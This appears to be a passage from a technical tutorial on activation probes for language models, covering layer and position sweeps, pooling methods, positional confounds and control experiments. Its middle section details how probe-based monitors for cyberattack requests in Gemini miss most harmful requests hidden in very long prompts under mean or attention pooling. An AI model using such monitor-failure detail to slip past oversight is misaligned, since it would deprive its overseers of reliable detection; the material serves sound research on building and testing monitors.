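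The separate test set is necessary because the best of many scores usually overstates that probe's true accuracy. Suppose a sweep covers 36 layers and 5 positions, and all 180 probes perform at chance on two equally common classes. On 120 examples, each probe's accuracy would typically be within about 4.6 percentage points of 50%. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 180 would have an accuracy of about 62%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces this excess but doesn't eliminate it.

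The same effect complicates comparisons between a narrow sweep and a wide one. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) probed a model's activations for the intensity of pain or pleasure described in a prompt. Extending the search from the last token to the last five markedly improved the best result. In the residual stream, probes explained up to 71% of the variance for pain, at the fourth token from the end, and up to 81% for pleasure, at the second token from the end. We should expect some improvement, because the best score among the last five tokens can't be lower than the score at the last token. Testing on new prompts would show how much of the improvement was real.

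A sweep report should include a table or heat map of the validation scores for every layer and position, the number of examples, and the chosen probe's test score with its uncertainty. It should also give the baselines' scores and any positions the researcher tried and dropped. With only the best score, readers can't tell a broad plateau, such as the one at Gemma's turn boundary, from a single high value that may be due to chance.

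If several positions work about equally well, practical constraints can decide between them. For example, a monitor that has to act before the reply needs a position in the prompt. If one position does much better or worse than both of its neighbours, an indexing error could be the cause, so it's worth printing the tokens again before interpreting the difference.

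## Combining readings from several positions

A probe at one well-chosen token works only if the researcher knows where to look. A harmful request can be anywhere in a long prompt, and a film review can express its opinion a little in every sentence. Pooling handles such cases by combining the activations or probe scores from many positions into one result. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that make forecasts, gives another reason to pool. It argues that each activation holds a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, so several positions together can reveal information that no single one retains.

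### Four ways to pool

Write h(t) for the activation at position t in a fixed layer, and suppose that the text has n tokens. A linear probe with weights w and offset b gives each position a score, and the common pooling methods combine the positions as follows:

```
s(t)      = w · h(t) + b

mean      = (1/n) Σ_t s(t)
maximum   = max_t s(t)
attention = Σ_t α(t) (v · h(t)),   α(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ_j exp(q · h(j))
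rolling   = max_i (1/T) [ s(i) + s(i+1) + … + s(i+T−1) ]
```

Attention pooling learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each position gets, and a vector v, which determines its score. Rolling-window pooling averages the scores in every run of T neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares all four methods with a last-token probe and with softmax pooling, which weights each score by a softmax over the scores themselves.

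Suppose the six tokens of a text score 0, 0, 4, 2, 0 and 0. The mean is 1, the maximum is 4, and the highest mean over a rolling window of two tokens is 3. If attention pooling puts half its weight on the third token and a tenth on each of the others, and v gives the same scores, the result is 2.2.

### Pooling activations or pooling scores

The formulas for the mean, the maximum and rolling windows pool scores. A researcher can also pool the activations first and apply the probe to the resulting vector, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) does for its linear probes. With a linear probe and the mean, the order makes no difference:

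```
(1/n) Σ_t (w · h(t) + b) = w · ( (1/n) Σ_t h(t) ) + b
```

Scoring tokens before pooling still has a practical advantage, because it gives each token its own score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores for its mean-pooled result and also plots them as heatmaps, which show the passages that raised the average.

The equation holds only for fixed weights. A probe trained on averaged activations usually has different weights from one trained on individual tokens, so a paper that reports "mean pooling" should specify which kind of probe was trained. If the probe is nonlinear, the order of averaging and applying the probe also matters at test time.

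With the maximum, it matters whether tokens are scored before or after pooling, even if the probe is linear. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weight vector w is (1, −1). Their scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives (3, 3), which has a score of 0 and isn't the activation of either token. Pooling activations this way also picks up any unusually large entry, so leaving out attention sinks is especially important.

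Averaging across positions loses information about which features occur together. Suppose two features have activations (1, 1) at one position in a text and (0, 0) at another. Their means are the same as in a text with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their covariance is 0.25 in the first text, where they occur together, and −0.25 in the second, where they alternate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* therefore also tests covariance pooling, which gives the probe information about how features vary together.

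### Dilution and false alarms

A longer text dilutes a single high score in the mean but not in the maximum. Suppose one token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The maximum is 10 at any length, but the mean is 1 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.01 in a text of 1,000. A threshold of 0.5 on the mean would catch the short text and miss the long one.

However, the maximum gives every harmless token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

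```
10 tokens:      1 − 0.999^10   ≈  1%
1,000 tokens:   1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%
```

Scores at neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, which slows the rise in false alarms as texts get longer but doesn't stop it. A higher threshold can compensate. If harmless scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, a threshold of 3.09 keeps false alarms at 1% for texts of 10 tokens, and 4.26 does so for 1,000. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so it's safer to set the threshold using harmless texts of the same length as those the probe will be used on.

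Attention pooling can detect a local signal in a short text but miss it in a long one. Suppose q · h(t) is 5 at the important token and 0 everywhere else. The important token then gets exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of any other token. Its share of the total weight is 94% in a 10-token text, 13% in a 1,000-token text and 0.015% in a million-token text. If the score being pooled is 10 at that token and 0 at the rest, the result falls from 9.4 to 1.3 to 0.0015.

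Rolling windows limit dilution because T stays the same however long the text is. With windows of ten tokens, the single token that scores 10 gives a result of 1 at any text length. Averaging within a window also smooths out isolated false alarms. If harmless scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a threshold of 0.98 is as strict for one window as 3.09 is for one token. Ten neighbouring tokens that each score 2 would then trigger the rolling probe but not a maximum over single tokens. Longer texts have more windows, so false alarms still increase with length.

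### Short training prompts and very long test prompts

Google DeepMind encountered both problems when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for short prompts and conversations, and chose the thresholds using short prompts. The harmful short prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

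For the long test prompts, they surrounded a request with code from public repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table shows how often each probe flagged harmless prompts and missed harmful ones:

| Pooling method | Short harmless, flagged | Long harmless, flagged | Short harmful, missed | Long harmful, missed |
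|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | **99.13%** |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | **87.88%** |
| Rolling windows with attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Maximum, default number of heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | **82.14%** | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

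The mean probe caught most of the short harmful prompts but almost none of the long ones, as expected from dilution. The probe with 20 heads, which adds up each head's highest token score, wrongly flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling method for their further experiments. It takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. This probe missed few long harmful prompts and flagged few long harmless ones, although its training data contained no long prompts.

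These probes differ in more than their pooling. For example, the attention and maximum probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, while the mean probe in the table is linear. A closer comparison comes from probes that the researchers trained with attention pooling but tested with the maximum. On long prompts, these missed none of the harmful ones and flagged 43.97% of the harmless ones, whereas attention pooling at test time missed 87.88% and flagged none. (In one passage, Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe's problem on long prompts as too many false alarms, but their own results show that it missed attacks.)

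The last row of the table shows that attention pooling can work on long prompts if the training data includes them. The failure in the second row therefore comes from the difference between training and test prompts as well as from the pooling formula. Including long prompts made training cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

The results combine the three placements of the harmful request, so they reflect length more than position. Long prompts also contain a lot of code, and some false alarms may come from what that code does rather than from the number of tokens. A test that varies the length of filler text and keeps the request at the same relative position would separate these effects.

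### Last token, mean or maximum

The best pooling method can depend on the property even when all texts are short. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three pooling methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of positive and negative Yelp reviews. They read activations a little under halfway through each network and pooled only the tokens of the answer or review.

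The table gives the AUC at the last token and the change in AUC with the other two methods. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons:

| Property | Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016* | −0.051* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092* |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013* | −0.101* |
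| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043* |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078* |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054* |

Averaging across positions worked slightly worse than using the last token for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though none of the sentiment gains was significant after correction. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt the sentiment results because a review expresses sentiment throughout. Whether an answer is true may become clear only near its end, when the model has processed the whole claim.

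The maximum looks much worse, but the researchers did not calculate a new probe direction for it, as they did for the mean using the averaged activations. Instead, they reused the direction from the last token and applied it to every token in the text. Activations at earlier tokens have their own averages and variation, so a direction that separates true from false answers at the end may measure something else in the middle. For example, if commas score 5 along this direction in every text and last tokens score between 0 and 2, the maximum shows only whether the text contains a comma.

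The researchers also tried the maximum with directions calculated from averaged activations, and this never did better than using the last token. They didn't calculate a direction from all the individual tokens, so their result shows that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other tokens, but not how well a maximum would work with a probe trained for it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* suggests that the maximum did best on two of its tasks because it captures the few strong signals in those texts.

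The rule is therefore to fit and apply a probe at the same kind of position, or to test whether it transfers. To test transfer, the researcher trains a second probe at the new positions and compares the two probes there, using labelled texts held out from training. For example, the grid-navigation probes of Dimofte and colleagues did better at sentence endings when trained there than when trained on random tokens.

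The choice between reading the last token and taking the mean over positions may hardly matter when a researcher fits a separate probe for each. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect a wrong intermediate result in a chain of arithmetic problems. At each method's best layer, the AUC was 0.985 to 0.994 with the last token and 0.980 to 0.997 with the mean, and the two never differed by more than 0.005 in the same model. But with scores this close to 1, the task could hardly have revealed a difference.

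The two methods do differ at layer 0. Last-token probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 at that layer, so the last token's input vector gave no information about the error. A mean at layer 0 combines the input vectors of all the tokens, so it can show which words or digits the text contains before the model has computed anything. Researchers who use mean pooling should report the layer-0 score as a baseline.

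### Embeddings of whole texts

Pooling also affects search results, because a search system returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Encoder models have no causal mask, so a special token at the start can attend to the whole text. Its vector can therefore serve as the embedding, instead of the last token's vector or an average.

One might expect a last-token embedding to favour the end of a document and a mean to treat all parts equally. Many embedding models instead favour the beginning. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, tested three models on passages of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions about the beginning, middle or end of each passage. The scores measure how high the correct passage ranks among the first ten results, with 100 as the best possible score:

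| Model | Pooling | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | start token | 87.16 | 78.01 | 72.23 |
| bge-m3-dense | start token | 88.77 | 78.39 | 71.88 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | last token | 88.54 | 78.83 | 65.61 |

The last-token model had the largest drop, although its pooling token is right next to the end of the passage. Commercial models can show the same tendency. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 86.09 for the beginning of the passage and 82.09 for the end.

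These questions concern different content, so questions about the end might be harder. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by joining three to six Wikipedia articles in different orders. They compared the embedding of the whole document with the embedding of each article on its own. Whichever article came first was the most strongly represented, both in a model that uses the start token and in one that uses the mean. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) shuffled the sentences of a text and found a similar advantage for the sentence that ended up first.

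The mean can represent some parts of the text more strongly than others even though it weights every token's activation equally, because attention has already mixed information between positions. Schuhmacher and colleagues also averaged each article's tokens separately within the joined document. The average for the first article stayed close to that article's own embedding, while the averages for later articles moved further from theirs.

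Pooling alone doesn't predict the size of the bias. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided documents into 20 equal parts and measured the drop in retrieval score from the best part to the worst, as a percentage of the best score. Averaged over ten models, the drop was 18% for documents of up to 512 tokens and 41% for documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. On the longer documents, the drop was 49% and 18% for two models that use last-token pooling, and 22% and 81% for two that use mean pooling. The model with the 81% drop, NV-Embed-v2, passes the activations through an extra attention layer before averaging them, and it favours the end of the document. It showed almost no bias on the shorter English passages in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*.

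Training data seems to have more influence. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight models on sets of questions whose answers were all at the beginning, all in the middle or all at the end of the document. All eight came to favour the position they had been trained on. On questions about the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On questions about text after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends. One of the encoder models showed the same pattern with start-token, mean, maximum and last-token pooling. Training on all three positions equally made the models much less sensitive to position.

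These biases don't necessarily apply to a general language model that hasn't been fine-tuned for search. Before fine-tuning, the last-token embedding of Qwen3-0.6B was about equally similar to each of the first nine tenths of a document and much more similar to the last tenth. If a researcher uses such a model's last token to represent a whole text, the final words will probably have extra influence.

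Michail and colleagues found that embedding each segment separately and averaging the results made the scores of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B nearly equal, at 77.67, 79.22 and 77.05, but lowered the score for the beginning by almost 11 points. Overall performance also fell in the two start-token models. A milder method worked better for all three models. In the upper half of the layers, it moves the pooling token's attention part of the way towards an equal share for every block of 128 tokens. With this method, the Qwen model scored 83.46, 81.15 and 75.63.

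### Local and spread-out signals

How much the choice between the mean and the maximum matters depends on how many tokens carry the signal. Take texts of 100 tokens whose scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In one case, the property raises every token's score by 0.2, and in the other it raises a single token's score by 5. The AUCs work out at about:

| Signal | Mean | Maximum |
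|---|---|---|
| Spread out: every token 0.2 higher | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Local: one token 5 higher | 0.64 | 0.99 |

With the spread-out signal, a probe at any single token would have an AUC of only 0.56. Averaging scores across tokens helps because it cancels some of the noise but keeps the signal. Real scores are correlated between neighbouring tokens, so averaging them helps less.

The mean therefore suits properties such as sentiment, language or writing style, which affect much of a text. For a local signal, such as one harmful request in a long document, the maximum or a rolling window is better. A window suits signals that last for several tokens, and should be roughly as long as the signal. Attention pooling can learn to handle either kind of signal, but it needs training texts about as long as the texts it will be used on.

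Token scores from some labelled examples can help show which kind of signal a property produces. A few high peaks in texts with the property suggest a local signal, while a small rise across most tokens suggests a spread-out one. The scores should come from a probe trained on tokens throughout the text, because a last-token probe can produce peaks unrelated to the property.

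## Separating position from the property under study

A probe can score well at a carefully chosen token without using the property under study. Suppose every true statement in a dataset has 12 tokens and every false one has 8, with no BOS token. The last token is then at index 11 in true statements and index 7 in false ones, so a probe that only detects whether the index is above 9 is 100% accurate. If the difference is smaller, with more than ten tokens in 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones, length alone still gives 70% accuracy when the classes are equally common.

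Studies of truth often probe the last token. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight probes for truth, lies and deception, including a logistic regression on the final token of true and false statements. Short statements end at early positions, where a RoPE model's activations probably contain the most information about token position, because absolute position affects attention scores mainly in the first 25 tokens.

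To measure how much position information each layer contains, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) trains a small network, or probe, on the layer to predict a token's index within the first 8,192 positions. Always guessing the same index gives an average error of 2,016 tokens, so a probe with an average error of 504 would reduce that error by 75%. A large reduction means that a probe for some other property could be using position, but doesn't show that it is.

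### Remaining length

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *How Much is Left?* that models also encode how much of their reply is still to come. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, using replies to seven prompt datasets. One probe predicts the reply's total length from the last prompt token. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length.

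A second probe predicts the number of remaining tokens from the activation at each token of the reply. The researchers compared it with a countdown, which starts from the prediction at the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token. The average errors for Llama, in tokens, include:

| Predictor | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 70.2 | 172.5 | 61.1 |
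| Countdown | 44.0 | 123.3 | 60.9 |
| Probe at each token | 36.6 | 123.6 | 50.1 |

The countdown is a position baseline because the only new information it uses after the prompt is the token index. The probe beat it by more than one token in 13 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, came within one token of it in two, and did worse in five. But once a reply runs longer than predicted, the countdown stays at zero even though the reply hasn't ended. A regression on the token index and the initial prediction would be a stricter baseline.

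This finding means that length can also confound probes at positions before the answer. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe at the last prompt token could predict correctness from the expected length alone. Matching the index of the probed token wouldn't prevent this, so the baseline for such a probe should include the length of the reply. The problem is smaller for statements that the researcher wrote, because the causal mask keeps information about their actual length out of earlier positions.

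### Splitting activations into position and context

One way to reduce the influence of position is to estimate its average effect and subtract it. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this with a method that resembles a two-way analysis of variance. They take many texts of equal length and write the activation at position t of text c, in a fixed layer, as a sum:

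```
h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

μ      = mean over all texts and positions
pos(t) = mean over texts at position t, minus μ
ctx(c) = mean over positions in text c, minus μ
```

The remainder, resid(c,t), is whatever the other three terms leave over. Suppose that there are two texts with two positions each, and that an activation is a single number:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Mean | Context effect |
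|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Text B | 0 | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 2 | 6 | **4** | |
| Position effect | −2 | +2 | | |

For text A at position 0, the global mean and the two effects add up to 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. The actual value is 4, so the remainder is +1. The other remainders are −1 for A at position 1, −1 for B at position 0 and +1 for B at position 1.

Song and Zhong applied the method to 6,400 texts per dataset. In most layers, the position effects lay close to a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often a spiral, so neighbouring positions had similar vectors. They were also nearly at right angles to the context effects, which formed clusters by document and topic. These are averages over layers for web text:

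| Model | Estimated dimensions of the position effects | Size relative to all variation | Cosine similarity between position and context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The position effects are much smaller in BLOOM and Llama 2, which don't add position vectors to the input, and they are less cleanly separated from context. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's cosine similarity was 0.32. The size of the effects is measured here as a ratio of largest singular values, which a single outlier can dominate, so it's worth recalculating without position 0.

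A similar curve appeared when BLOOM processed random tokens, so the curve isn't just a product of typical wording. In the last few layers, however, the position effects can collapse into fewer dimensions.

These models are old, but the method also works with other encodings. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used it on versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had RoPE, a distance penalty or no position encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages differed between positions throughout the text.

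### What subtraction leaves behind

Subtracting the position effects in the example changes text A from (4, 6) to (6, 4) and text B from (0, 6) to (2, 4). Both positions now have a mean of 4, so no linear rule can separate them. But the values at position 0 are 6 and 2, while those at position 1 are both 4, so a nonlinear probe could still identify position 0 by how far its values are from 4. Subtracting an average can't remove this interaction between text and position.

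Subtracting the mean for each index also leaves information about token identity. Sentences tend to start with capitalised words and end with full stops, so a probe can still infer a token's place in the sentence from the token itself. The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a token's distance from the start of its clause, or of the expected remaining length, either. Removing a single direction does even less. In the Llama model, removing the best position direction reduced leakage by only 3%.

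Subtracting the average activation at each index can also remove the property itself. If true statements always end at index 11 and false ones at index 7, the average at index 11 includes everything that true statements have in common. Subtracting each index's average then makes the two classes' means equal, even if the model represents truth clearly. The position effects should therefore be estimated from a separate set of texts in which length and label are unrelated.

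Position effects could overlap with a direction for truth or intent, even though they are nearly orthogonal to Song and Zhong's context effects. That near-orthogonality is only partly reassuring because each context effect is an average over a whole text, so it mostly reflects the text's topic.

Subtracting position effects inside a running model, rather than from saved activations, can make the model's predictions much worse. When Dong and colleagues removed the position effects of the first four tokens from attention in their RoPE model, its perplexity rose from about 6 to more than 1,000.

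### Controls and their expected results

Since subtraction is incomplete, a probing study also needs controls. The table gives the result to expect from each one if the probe relies on position alone:

| Control | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only index and length | about as accurate as the probe |
| Same positions in both classes | the probe falls to chance |
| Neutral prefixes of different lengths | the probe's scores move with the prefix length |
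| Positions held out from training | the probe does much worse at the new positions |
| Classifier that sees only the token | worse than the probe, unless tokens reveal position |
| Related examples kept in one split | little change from a random split |

### Index and length alone

The classifier for this baseline needs to be flexible, for example with a separate estimate for each range of lengths. A linear classifier would miss the relationship between length and truth in a dataset where true statements have medium lengths and false ones are either short or long. The baseline should use the same training and test examples as the probe.

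*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can change the result. The researchers probed 16 models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, at the end of a prompt that asked about the property and at the end of a neutral sentence containing the same word. When the prompts included three worked examples, the neutral sentence seemed to keep half of the last-letter signal, measured against always guessing the most common answer. None of the signal remained when the researchers used a stricter baseline, the best of several classifiers given only the word's length and its set of letters.

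Merzouk and colleagues predicted the length of Llama's replies on GSM8K. A constant guess had an error of 58.7 tokens, a regression on the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, and a probe had an error of 42.3. The prompt's length and words therefore account for half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

### Matching positions across classes

To match positions, the researcher pairs each true statement with a false one that has the same number of tokens, so that both last tokens have the same index. Testing the original probe on these pairs shows whether it relied on position. Training a new probe on them shows whether the property can be read without using position, which may be possible even if the original probe used only the index.

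If the researcher generates the texts, assigning positions at random is simpler. In Enouen and Galhotra's box prompts, any object could appear at any place in the list, so the place gave no information about the object.

Matching on length doesn't remove other shortcuts. One of Acharya and colleagues' tasks was to count how often a letter occurs in a word. In their first dataset, high counts came mostly from long words, and length alone predicted the count with 44% accuracy, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer. They rebuilt the dataset with equal numbers of examples for every combination of length and count, but the word-only baseline still reached 61%. The number of repeated letters predicted the count with 59% accuracy. The letter in the question predicted it with 46% accuracy, partly because about half of the questions with a count of three asked about "e".

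The researchers also had to fix the number of repeated letters and balance the letters in the questions before these shortcuts fell to about the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The full word-only baseline was then 40%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models.

Even when positions are matched, a probe can also separate two groups by something other than the property under study. Yen compared 108 claims in which the model had restored the true year with 62 in which it had copied the altered one. All the claims came from the same texts and instruction and were at the same kind of position. The transferred probe had an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. But probes trained directly on the claims reached 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, and they separated two versions of the source text just as easily. Matching had ruled out position as an explanation, but the comparison still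 wasn't specific to conflicts between text and memory.

### Adding a neutral prefix

A prefix such as "Here is a sentence." increases every later index without changing the statement. The test needs some care, because adding the same prefix everywhere can leave the AUC unchanged. Take a probe whose score is simply the index, and the statements of 12 and 8 tokens:

| Ten-token prefix added to | Last index, true | Last index, false | AUC |
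|---|---|---|---|
| no statements | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| all statements | 21 | 17 | 1 |
| false statements only | 11 | 17 | 0 |

Adding the prefix to every statement raises the scores of both classes by ten and keeps them in the same order, so the AUC does not change. However, the old threshold of 9 now labels every statement as true, and accuracy falls to 50%. Researchers should therefore report the change in scores as well as the AUC, and vary the prefix length between statements. Adding the prefix to only one class can test a trained probe, but it should not be done in training because a new probe could just detect the prefix.

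A probe that measures the statement's length rather than the index would pass the prefix test but fail on statements matched for length. Using both controls can therefore distinguish these explanations.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends applying one frozen probe direction in every condition and reporting its results alongside those of newly trained probes. If only the new probes work, the information is still there but in a different form.

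A prefix also changes the context, and even a very short one can have an effect. Acharya and colleagues found that placing a question before a word made the word's last letter easier to read from the word's own tokens in all 16 models. But changing a neutral opening from "The word" to "In the word" shifted accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05, and a question added nothing measurable beyond such a change, so the improvement need not mean that the models were preparing for the question. Using several prefixes of the same length helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of position.

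Chat templates are prefixes too, so they shift the tokens after them to later positions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* notes that a truth probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chats. The shift in position may contribute, but the template also changes the context and the model's task, so this failure alone isn't evidence that the probe used position.

### Testing on new positions

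Another approach is to train a probe on short texts and test it on longer ones. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using small models trained on balanced brackets. Their probe predicted depth, the number of brackets open at each point. For `([{}])`, the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

On sequences similar to its training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. A probe trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested on sequences of at least 128 had a correlation of only 0.18. Its R² was −2.20, meaning it predicted depth much less accurately than always guessing the average would.

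The model still matched distant brackets with at least 99.4% accuracy on the long sequences, and a probe for the most recent open bracket stayed at 100%, so the activations were still informative at the new positions. The depth probe may have done worse because it relied on position, or because long sequences can contain depths that are rare in short ones.

It is also useful to score the probe separately at each position, because position is then constant and can't improve the score. Sharma and colleagues' depth probe had a correlation of about 0.40 to 0.45 within each part of the sequence, compared with 0.67 overall. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from differences between positions, although a narrower range of depths within each part would also lower the correlation.

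A fair test on longer texts must keep everything learned from the training positions fixed, including the averages and standard deviations used to rescale the activations. Rescaling with statistics from the longer texts could hide a shift in the activations. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* follows this rule when it trains position probes on positions 128 to 8,191 and tests them on texts of 32,000 tokens.

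Testing on another dataset with different lengths is a broader version of this control. Merzouk and colleagues did this with probes that predict remaining length. Probes trained on natural language made better predictions than the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on replies that only counted up or down did so in 2 of 28, which suggests that they had mostly learned the pattern of their own dataset.

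### The token itself

A classifier given only the token ID shows how much of a result comes from token identity. A probe on layer 0 is nearly equivalent in RoPE models, but not in GPT-2, which adds position vectors at the input.

Acharya and colleagues found that 73% of the last-letter signal at a word's final token was already present at layer 0. No word appeared in both their training and test data, but different words can share a final token. If "walking" and "reading" both end in the token "ing", a probe trained on "walking" can predict that "reading" ends in "g" without learning anything general about spelling.

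The same problem affects a result on remaining length. In Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K, the probe's prediction of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. At other tokens in similar parts of other replies, it fell by an average of 0.7. Position can't explain the jump, because the index increases by only one at each step. However, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may only have learned that "Wait" tends to come before a lot of text. A stronger test would compare only "Wait" tokens and check whether the probe predicts which ones have more text after them.

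Yen checked token identity by splitting the matched claims into those that ended in a year and those that didn't. The AUCs were 0.99 and 0.98, so the result wasn't due to the final token being a year. When the model answers with a symbol, *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends breaking the link between the symbol and its meaning, for example by making "A" stand for "true" in half the prompts and "false" in the other half.

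### Keeping related examples together

Many datasets contain pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Yen trained probes on such pairs, in which one passage agreed with the model's knowledge and the other conflicted with it. When a random split separated pairs between the training and test data, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. It was 0.56 when Yen kept both members of each pair in the same split.

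Accuracy can fall below chance because the closest training example to a test text is its partner, which has the opposite label. Suppose 80% of the examples are in the training data and a classifier copies the label of the closest one. It will be wrong whenever the partner is in the training data, and if it is right half the time in the other 20% of cases, its accuracy will be 10%. If related examples usually have the same label, as with several sampled answers to an easy question, a random split makes a probe look better than it is.

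A grouped split prevents leakage between related examples, but it doesn't test whether a probe relies on position. If length predicts the label throughout the dataset, a probe can use it on new examples as easily as on old ones, so its accuracy will be about the same with or without grouping. The control is still necessary because leakage can distort every comparison in the other tests and affect the choice of layer. Yen's earlier split led to the choice of layer 20, where the transferred probe had an AUC of only 0.63 on the matched claims. Even with pairs kept together, accuracy on the training task was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), although the probe transferred much better at layer 28.

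### Features that follow position

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features need similar checks. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most. If those texts are all long, or the feature is active mainly at the start of sentences, the feature may respond to position even though its name describes a topic.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found features that track position among those active on a large share of tokens. Some track a token's position in the sentence, others its position in the paragraph or the whole text. The paper counts a feature as positional if its rank correlation with the relevant position is above 0.4 or below −0.4. One paragraph feature didn't change when the researchers inserted extra newlines, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than the newline token. Features that track full stops were hard to distinguish from ones that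 track newlines.

The controls for probes also work for features, with small changes. For a feature that seems to detect false statements, the researcher can compare its activation on true and false statements at matched positions, then add neutral prefixes of different lengths. If the feature only tracks token index, the difference between true and false statements will disappear at matched positions, and the activation will change with prefix length. A feature that tracks position within the sentence may not respond to the prefix, so the statements also have to be matched on that position.

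The norm of an activation can also make a feature look positional. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that 13.4% of the 64,450 active features in one standard SAE mainly encoded an activation's direction, while the rest mainly encoded its norm. Norms are extreme at position 0 and at some full stops, so a feature that encodes norm may seem to detect the start of a text or the end of a sentence. Plotting the feature against both norm and position can show which one it follows.

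### Reconstruction error along the text

An SAE's reconstruction error is the difference between an activation and the SAE's approximation of it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) measured how this error changes with token position in texts of 1,024 tokens. They used SAEs for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and excluded special tokens such as BOS. The error rose quickly from almost zero over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it kept rising until about position 100 and stayed nearly flat after that. For the feed-forward network, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For the residual stream, it levelled off more gradually.

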